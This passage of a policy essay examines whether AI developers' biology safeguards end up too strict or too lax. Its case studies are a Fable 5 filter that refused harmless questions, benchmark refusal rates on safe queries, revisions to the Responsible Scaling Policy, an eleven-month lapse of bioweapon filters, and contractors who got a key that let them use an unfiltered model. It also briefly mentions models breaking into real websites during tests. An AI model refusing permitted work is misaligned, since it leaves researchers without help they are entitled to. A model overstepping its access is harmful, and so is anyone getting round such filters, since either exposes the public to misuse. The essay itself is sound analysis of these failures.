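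Three days later, Anthropic suspended the model because of a US export-control order unrelated to the biology filter. Punto Informatico's *Fable 5* reports that Amazon had found a way around the model's cybersecurity protections.

Users complained again when Fable 5 returned around 1 July. NDTV Profit reported that some had posted screenshots of the filter's warnings after asking about mitochondria or how a caterpillar turns into a butterfly. Derya Unutmaz, a physician, posted that the model had refused to list the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research and that he would waste no more time on it. Others threatened to cancel their subscriptions. Users saw a notice that the safeguards were "intentionally broad right now" and might flag safe work.

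On 7 August, Anthropic announced the retrained filter, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The company had rewritten the rules for what the filter allows, consulted internal and outside experts, and trained the filter on new examples. The old filter had a wide safety margin, so it blocked many questions that were very likely harmless to make sure it caught the dangerous ones. The new filter has a narrower margin, though by design it still sends questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model.

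### The critics

The most sweeping criticism is Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, written by an anonymous biologist and published in June. The biologist argues that all technology has good and bad uses, so anyone who wants special restrictions on one technology should have to show that its balance of harm and benefit is unusually bad. The biologist thinks Anthropic has offered imagined scenarios instead of evidence, and warns that if a company keeps announcing that its product is dangerous, governments may impose rules that outlast the company's own filters.

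The complaint about evidence is partly fair. In the trials described earlier, AI helped novices a good deal with biology tasks on a computer but little, if at all, in a laboratory. But nobody can have data on AI-assisted pandemics before the first one, so requiring such data would rule out any precaution.

The essay's main scientific argument is that progress in biology depends on slow experiments, which reasoning can't replace. If so, Fable 5 is worth less to researchers than Anthropic claims, but it is also worth less to attackers, who need experiments too. Both b and u would be lower, so the argument doesn't show that the filter is too strict.

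In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), the scientists Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick reported a small test they ran after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. Quick asked how saponin, a soap-like compound, breaks open human cells, which helps laboratories remove human DNA from a patient's sample so that they can identify the microbes in it. Opus 5.5 refused to answer, but the older Opus 5 did, and Quick graded its answer 75%. Four models that anyone can download also answered. He graded them between 60% and 85%, depending on the model and its settings, and DeepSeek's best answer cost five cents.

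This was a single question, and Quick both wrote it and graded the answers. As in the Lassa case, there were good substitutes, so the refusal probably hindered the researchers little and would probably have hindered an attacker little.

Lu and Lewis make a different criticism in *Governance strategies for biological AI* (2025), which they wrote for policymakers before Fable 5 existed. They argue that calling biological AI "dual-use" directs attention to reducing its risks and often obscures its benefits. They want governments to pay for research that companies neglect, such as new antibiotics and treatments for very rare diseases, and to monitor where the benefits of AI could arrive sooner. Monitoring would bear on the premise that nobody traces lost discoveries, because it would give someone the job of looking for them. Public spending could also make up for some of the research a filter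 prevents. But neither proposal shows that any particular filter is too strict, and Lu and Lewis accept that protecting biosecurity involves hard choices.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic defended the broad filter by saying that the company would otherwise have held back the whole model for weeks or months. This defence is convincing if those were the only options. Biologists would have had to use Opus 4.8 either way, so compared with a delay, the filter did little more than annoy them, and everyone else got a better model sooner.

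But a company chooses its own release date and could have started refining the filter earlier. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, notes that the launch came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed for its stock market listing. A strict filter can therefore come from a company's wish to release a model quickly as well as from its fear of blame, and an outsider who sees only the filter can't tell which.

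The reply also becomes weaker with time. It justified blocking questions about caterpillars for the two months or so that Anthropic took to get a better filter, but it doesn't justify the continuing restrictions on virology and molecular design, which Anthropic defends on the grounds that the work itself is dangerous.

Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, wrote at launch that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy". His comment doesn't fit the idea that officials see no downside to refusing, although a company can admit a mistake more easily when it has already promised to correct it.

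### Whose complaints brought relief

Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards several times in less than three months, so the claim that nothing corrects excessive strictness is false for that model. But some groups waited much longer than others for changes.

| People affected | First relief | Days after launch |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 10 June: Anthropic made its hidden limits on their work visible | 1 |
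| People with everyday health and school questions | 7 August: the retrained filter let most of them through | 59 |
| Software security professionals | 1 September: they could use the new version, Fable 5.1, to find vulnerabilities | 84 |
| Professional biologists | 1 September: Anthropic announced the first participants in an access programme | 84, and only for a few |

The AI developers show that a small group can get a quick response by complaining loudly. Anthropic estimated that its hidden limits affected about 0.03% of traffic, yet well-known researchers accused it of "secret sabotage". Within about a day, it gave way by telling developers when it was limiting their answers, but it kept the limits. This was an easier concession to make than letting a virologist use the full model.

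Biologists had reason to expect help sooner, because Anthropic said at launch that some biomedical researchers could join an access programme in the coming weeks. Anthropic announced in *Made with Fable 5.1* that it had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government. Approved scientists can use Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser biology safeguards. Only certain US organisations had access at first, so the Nigerian Lassa researcher could not have used it.

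Anthropic's own results suggest that the biologists who waited may have lost a lot. The company had Mythos 5.1 design protein binders, which two outside laboratories tested. Nearly half of the designs worked across 12 targets, whereas 10% to 15% is typical. At those rates, a team needs to test about two designs to find one that works, instead of seven to ten. One target was a protein from the deadly Nipah virus. However, biologists without access can use Opus 5 and specialised design tools, so the results should be compared with what they could achieve on the same 12 targets. Anthropic also has an interest in reporting impressive figures.

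OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* follows a similar pattern. OpenAI says it takes a conservative approach to dual-use work and acknowledges "high friction for some researchers". It offers a less restricted service to vetted institutions that have service agreements with it. Scientists outside those institutions still face the friction, and a complaint from one small laboratory probably has less influence than many users posting screenshots about caterpillars.

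Commercial interest should eventually work in biologists' favour, because a company that wants scientists as customers has a reason to listen to them. In August, Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions (*Expanding our support for scientists*, 2026). But a subscription doesn't remove the filter, and biologists who had already switched to another model might not bother to complain.

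Anthropic also employs biologists. It opened an AI-powered biology laboratory in September (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*), and it had earlier said that Mythos 5 made its protein designers about ten times faster at parts of their work. These biologists can tell management what outside scientists are missing. But if they work without the filter, they have less reason to press for a change than the people it blocks.

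### Are specialist requests simply more dangerous?

A company that ignored complaints might have loosened its safeguards for the same groups in the same order. Explaining how caterpillars turn into butterflies doesn't help an attacker, so any benefit is enough to justify answering. Suppose an answer to a school question is worth $1 and an answer to a virologist is worth $150. Blocking the virologist's request is then the better choice only if it is more than 150 times as dangerous as the school question, and the real difference is probably much larger.

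Anthropic's September report on misuse gives this explanation some support. The five cases described earlier involved dangerous viruses and toxins, which the filter still restricts. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's work on such threats, said that people rarely ask a model outright to build a weapon and that the danger comes from many small pieces of specialised help (Leong, 2026, *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*). Checking that an applicant works in a laboratory would not have excluded these users. The evidence is somewhat circular, since filters designed to detect virology will mostly find virologists. The scientists' aims also remain unknown.

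Greater danger explains why specialists came last, but not why models refuse specialist questions that experts consider safe. Opus 5.5 is the best test of this. Anthropic gave it the strict filter because, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its abilities in biology differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1. The card also reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests in the company's standard tests. In biology, however, SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that on 29 October Opus 5.5 answered only 37.3% of the questions that BioTIER's experts had judged safe for anyone. The lowest score in the original study was 76.3%.

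A week later, Opus 5.5 answered 56.7% of the 144 questions, about 28 more than before, and still refused about 99% of the hazardous questions. SecureBio attributes the change to the filter. The extra refusals in October had therefore added almost no protection that this benchmark could detect. They may have added some that it couldn't, because BioTIER's questions are plainly worded and a stricter filter might stop more disguised dangerous questions. In ordinary use, a weaker model would have answered many of the questions. According to *Anthropic запретила Opus 5.5 помогать в разработке LLM* (2026), a Russian news report, Opus 5.5 passes flagged biology requests to Opus 5 unless the user turns this off.

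Even the November change did little for specialists, because Opus 5.5 still refused nearly all of the 149 dual-use questions. The share it answered of the dual-use and safe questions combined, which is the relevant set for a verified scientist, rose only from about 18% to 28%. The access programme is meant to close this gap, but the benchmark doesn't test the version that approved scientists use.

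Some other developers have not become stricter, although we would expect them all to if fear of blame made every developer too strict. xAI's Grok 4.7, for example, refused 88.5% of the hazardous questions in early October and about 80% in early November, and it answered nearly all the safe ones throughout. Developers may differ in how much they think they have to lose or in how dangerous they think the help is. Either way, excessive strictness is a risk at some companies rather than a general tendency of the industry.

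The argument fits vetting better than it fits the filter for everyday users. An official who approves a scientist's access might be blamed if the scientist later misuses the model, but an official who leaves an application waiting probably won't hear about the vaccine that came late. Britain is trying to make one body responsible for both research and security. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, its new AI Biosecurity Lab is supposed to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The lab has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic.

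A company that runs an access programme could also easily show part of the loss by publishing how many scientists apply, how many it turns down, how long the others wait and what they work on. Critics of drug regulators could cite review times, which fell once Congress set a target.

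## The argument that safeguards become too lax

The opposite argument also has four premises. Developers see revenue, usage and complaints every day, but a working safeguard produces no visible success. Most of the damage from misuse would fall on outsiders, and rivals gain customers by being more permissive. If all four hold, developers will keep loosening their safeguards until something goes wrong. For example, a product manager who wants to loosen a biology filter can say how many users it blocked last week and how many of them cancelled, but a colleague who wants to keep the filter can't name one attack it prevented. Voters similarly reward presidents for disaster relief but not for preparedness.

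The premise about outsiders matters most for the largest attacks, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. In the earlier example of a $1 trillion attack, answering a request did an expected $150 of good and $100 of harm, of which the company bore $25. If each refusal costs the company $30 in cancelled subscriptions, it rightly answers. If the attack would do $20 trillion of damage, the expected harm rises to $2,000 per request. But the company's expected loss is still $25, so it still answers, which is now a serious mistake. This calculation leaves out that executives also care about not causing a pandemic.

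### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, originally relied on if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, such as helping someone make biological weapons, the company would introduce stricter safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't introduce the required safeguards in time. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

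Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. Telling whether a model had crossed a capability threshold had proved much harder than expected, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to meet the requirements for more capable models by itself. For example, the research organisation RAND describes a level of security meant to stop the world's most capable state hackers, and considers it currently impossible to achieve.

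Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. Firstpost quotes a company statement that gave "heightened competition" as a reason for the change.

Safeguards could become too lax even if companies care only about the public. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers serve the same users. If both have strict filters, they prevent $1 billion of expected harm a year but forgo $400 million in benefit. If only one is strict, most attackers and many researchers switch to the other, so the filter prevents $50 million of harm and forgoes $100 million in benefit. Compared with neither being strict, the public is $600 million better off if both are and $50 million worse off if only one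 is. Each developer should therefore be strict only if it expects the other to be, and both could end up lax although neither wanted that.

A conditional promise suits this situation. Anthropic promised to follow its own recommendations for the industry where it could be confident that other relevant developers were doing the same, and it kept an appendix of commitments about competitors in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). But such a promise works only if developers can check on one another. If each developer could win enough customers by being the only lax one, they might all break the promise, and an outside rule would be necessary.

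The rewrite supports the premise that rivals matter, since Anthropic said they do and admitted that its safety goals can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". The rewrite is weaker evidence that safeguards get looser. GovAI notes that Anthropic did not lower any existing protections. Anthropic also said that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while others continue, had not yet arisen. In a later version, it stated more clearly that it remained free to pause.

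Anthropic gave up a promise that might have bound it later. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by someone involved in it, says that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. The writer accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression of a stronger commitment. One reader replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. A promise to pause matters most when pausing would be expensive, which is also when a company has most reason to revise it.

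Anthropic (2026) publishes a log of revisions to its policy, and several of them relaxed a requirement around the time it became hard to meet. In October 2024, after running some tests three days late, the company extended the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the month it activated stricter safeguards, it widened the group of insiders that its security did not have to stop. In May 2026, it revised its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, which Version 3.0 had set at AI that could significantly help attackers make them. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new threshold depends only on whether AI can substitute for scarce human expertise. He thinks a company needs much better reasons to change a rule when a model is about to cross it. But some revisions made the policy stricter, such as one in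 March 2025 that added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes.

The wording of the policy is also a poor guide to what Anthropic does. Two weeks after the company loosened its written requirement by narrowing the threshold, it launched Fable 5 with a stricter filter that blocked almost all biology questions. This was similar to its plan under version 3.0 for a model that crossed the old threshold, which was to extend its filters to a wider range of uses.

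### Precaution without proof

Developers have also imposed strict safeguards before anything went wrong. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, which include filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, although it had not established that its models were dangerous enough to require them. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. These decisions count against the view that developers simply loosen safeguards until there is a disaster.

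Anthropic's account of its decision also shows how poor measurement can lead one company to adopt stricter safeguards while making it harder to tighten them across the industry. Its models now pass most of the biology tests that are quick and easy to run, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't prove that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Because of this uncertainty, Anthropic became stricter with its own models but had a weak case when it asked other developers and governments to act.

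Precautions are easier to take when they cost little and disrupt few users. Anthropic says it introduced the ASL-3 protections at a reasonable cost to the company, and in tests its early filters blocked well under 1% of ordinary traffic. Fable 5's filter annoyed many more users, and Anthropic soon loosened it for everyday questions, though not for the most dangerous subjects. Refusal rates on dangerous questions still vary widely between developers, so competition hasn't pushed them all to the same level of permissiveness.

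### Eleven months without a filter

A company's safeguards can also become lax by accident. Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and said it would continually monitor whether they were sufficient. From that month until April 2026, its biological-weapons filters did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 Risk Report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

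About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors vetted them, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers the filters were meant to stop. Anthropic acknowledged that, before April 2026, an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

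The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the records of what the filters would have blocked, so nobody could have found the problem by checking those records. A contractor also wouldn't complain that a model had answered a question, but users posted screenshots within days when Fable 5 refused harmless ones.

Safeguards can end up too lax even if engineers make them too strict just as often, because mistakes that make them too lax take longer to notice. The average number of faults in place at any time is the rate at which they arise multiplied by how long each one lasts. Suppose that once a year an engineer accidentally makes a filter too strict, and once a year an engineer accidentally switches one off. If users report the first kind of fault within a week, the average number in place is about 0.02 (1/52). If the second kind lasts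 eleven months, the average is about 0.92 (11/12). Anthropic's filters would then usually be laxer than its managers believed, although this count ignores how serious the faults are, and the contractors' traffic was only a small part of what the company's models handle.

The lapse is therefore good evidence that people have trouble noticing when a safeguard fails. The faulty setting brought Anthropic no customers, so the lapse gives no reason to think the company loosened a filter for money.

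In a related incident, noticing the problem appears to have been harder than fixing it. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without its biological filters. The access stayed open for several weeks, until someone outside the company alerted Anthropic in April 2026. Anthropic then contained the problem within 90 minutes.

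Anthropic also missed the gap in its own risk assessment. In February 2026, while the filters were still off, it published a report that rated the risk from its models as very low. The company had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk, and now says the rating should have been low rather than very low. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité de ses IA* gives the new rating for chemical and biological weapons as low but not negligible. Anthropic also now thinks it is more likely to have similar problems it doesn't know about. Mowshowitz agrees that this is the right thing to worry about, because such mistakes often last a long time and affect many conversations. But he had expected mistakes at least as bad, and he gives the company credit for disclosing these.

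### What the absence of known harm leaves open

Nobody has linked an attack to the contractors' conversations, but this is very weak evidence that the lapse was safe, for the same reason as with the pathogen laws. Even if the lapse had raised the yearly probability of a major attack tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, the chance of eleven months without one would still have been about 97%. An attacker who got help in the last month of the lapse might still be preparing.

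Anthropic's review of the conversations is better evidence. The company used Claude Sonnet 5 to check everything people had typed during those months, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the other 62 and a random sample of 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might have been dual-use but no clear misuse. Anthropic concluded that the lapse was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

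The red-teaming transcripts are the weak point. Anthropic said that a red-teaming job would have given an attacker the access they needed, and the job would also have been good cover for dangerous questions. If one of the 378 transcripts came from a real attacker, a random sample of 30 had about an 8% chance (30/378) of including it. Reading all 378 would have been quick compared with checking 133 million exchanges. Even then, staff might not have been able to tell an attacker from a red-teamer by their questions, and Sonnet 5 might have missed requests that hid their purpose.

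The review therefore suggests that widespread, obvious misuse is unlikely, but it provides much less evidence about a single careful attacker, who could account for nearly all the expected harm. Outsiders also can't check the conclusion. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, has had the power to request an external review of the company's risk reports, but it did not request one for the August report.

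### Punishment for wrong permission

A company that permits too much may face lawsuits, lost customers and government action. These threats do have some effect once a failure becomes public. After Anthropic's models broke into real websites during security tests, Representative Casar wrote to ask the company whether it would guarantee that this could not happen again, and complained that its earlier reply had not answered him. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company extended its monitoring to most of its internal use of AI agents and asked outside testers of less restricted models to follow new rules.

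But punishment depends on someone noticing the failure. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic found the break-ins only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its past tests. A failure with no known victim also attracts less attention. The Next Web considered the missing biology filters more serious than the August report's rating of the risk from misaligned models, but notes that most coverage led with the rating. Lawsuits have a similar limit, because someone who suffered harm would have to show that a model contributed to it.

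Harsh punishment could also backfire if it fell mainly on companies that report their own mistakes. Anthropic says it disclosed these failures partly so that other developers would check for the same problems. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. If Anthropic lost customers for its disclosure while its rivals kept quiet, other companies would learn not to examine their own safeguards too closely.

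### Who sees and pays for each mistake

Incentives differ between people in the same company as well as between companies. They also differ for a developer that publishes its model's weights, because anyone can then run a copy on their own computers without the developer's filters or monitoring. Contractors had that kind of access to Anthropic's models for eleven months, whereas users of a published model have it permanently.

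| Decision-maker | Wrong restriction | Wrong permission | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company leadership | Sees complaints and lost revenue, and pays for them | Sees traced or detected misuse; pays up to the value of the company | Either, depending on competition and the chance of being blamed |
| Safety staff | See some complaints; pay little | See test results and detected misuse; pay in blame if they missed a danger | Too strict |
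| Product staff | See complaints and cancellations; pay by missing their targets | See almost nothing before their next review; pay little unless there is a scandal | Too lax |
| Regulator | Sees complaints from companies, but rarely the lost research; pays if politicians want faster growth | Sees public incidents and what companies disclose; pays in hearings and lost reputation | Too strict if blame dominates; too lax if political pressure does |
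| Open-weight developer | Sees complaints and fewer downloads; pays in lost users | Sees little of how people use the copies; pays little if nobody can trace the harm | Too lax |

Nobody listed in the table sees the discovery that a refusal prevented or the attack that a filter stopped. They can respond only to the parts of each outcome they see, so the same gap in measurement can push product staff towards a looser filter and safety staff towards a stricter one, as the multitask model predicted. Both groups may be sincere, and giving both the missing information could bring their views closer.

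Regulators depend on companies for much of what they know. Anthropic predicted in its September report on misuse that AI providers would continue to see threats in real-world use that governments can't, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. A regulator that waits for incidents to become public would learn of the contractor lapse only if the company disclosed it. If it could inspect safeguards directly, it could discover a switched-off filter without waiting for an attack.

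Mistakes in a filter last longest when neither product staff nor safety staff receive complaints or warnings about it. When both do, they can at least argue about the filter. The contractors had no reason to complain about getting answers, and the records that would have alerted safety staff were switched off. A mistake that blocks a vaccine researcher in Nigeria who can't apply to an American access programme can also last, because product staff have no large customer to lose and safety staff have no misuse to investigate.
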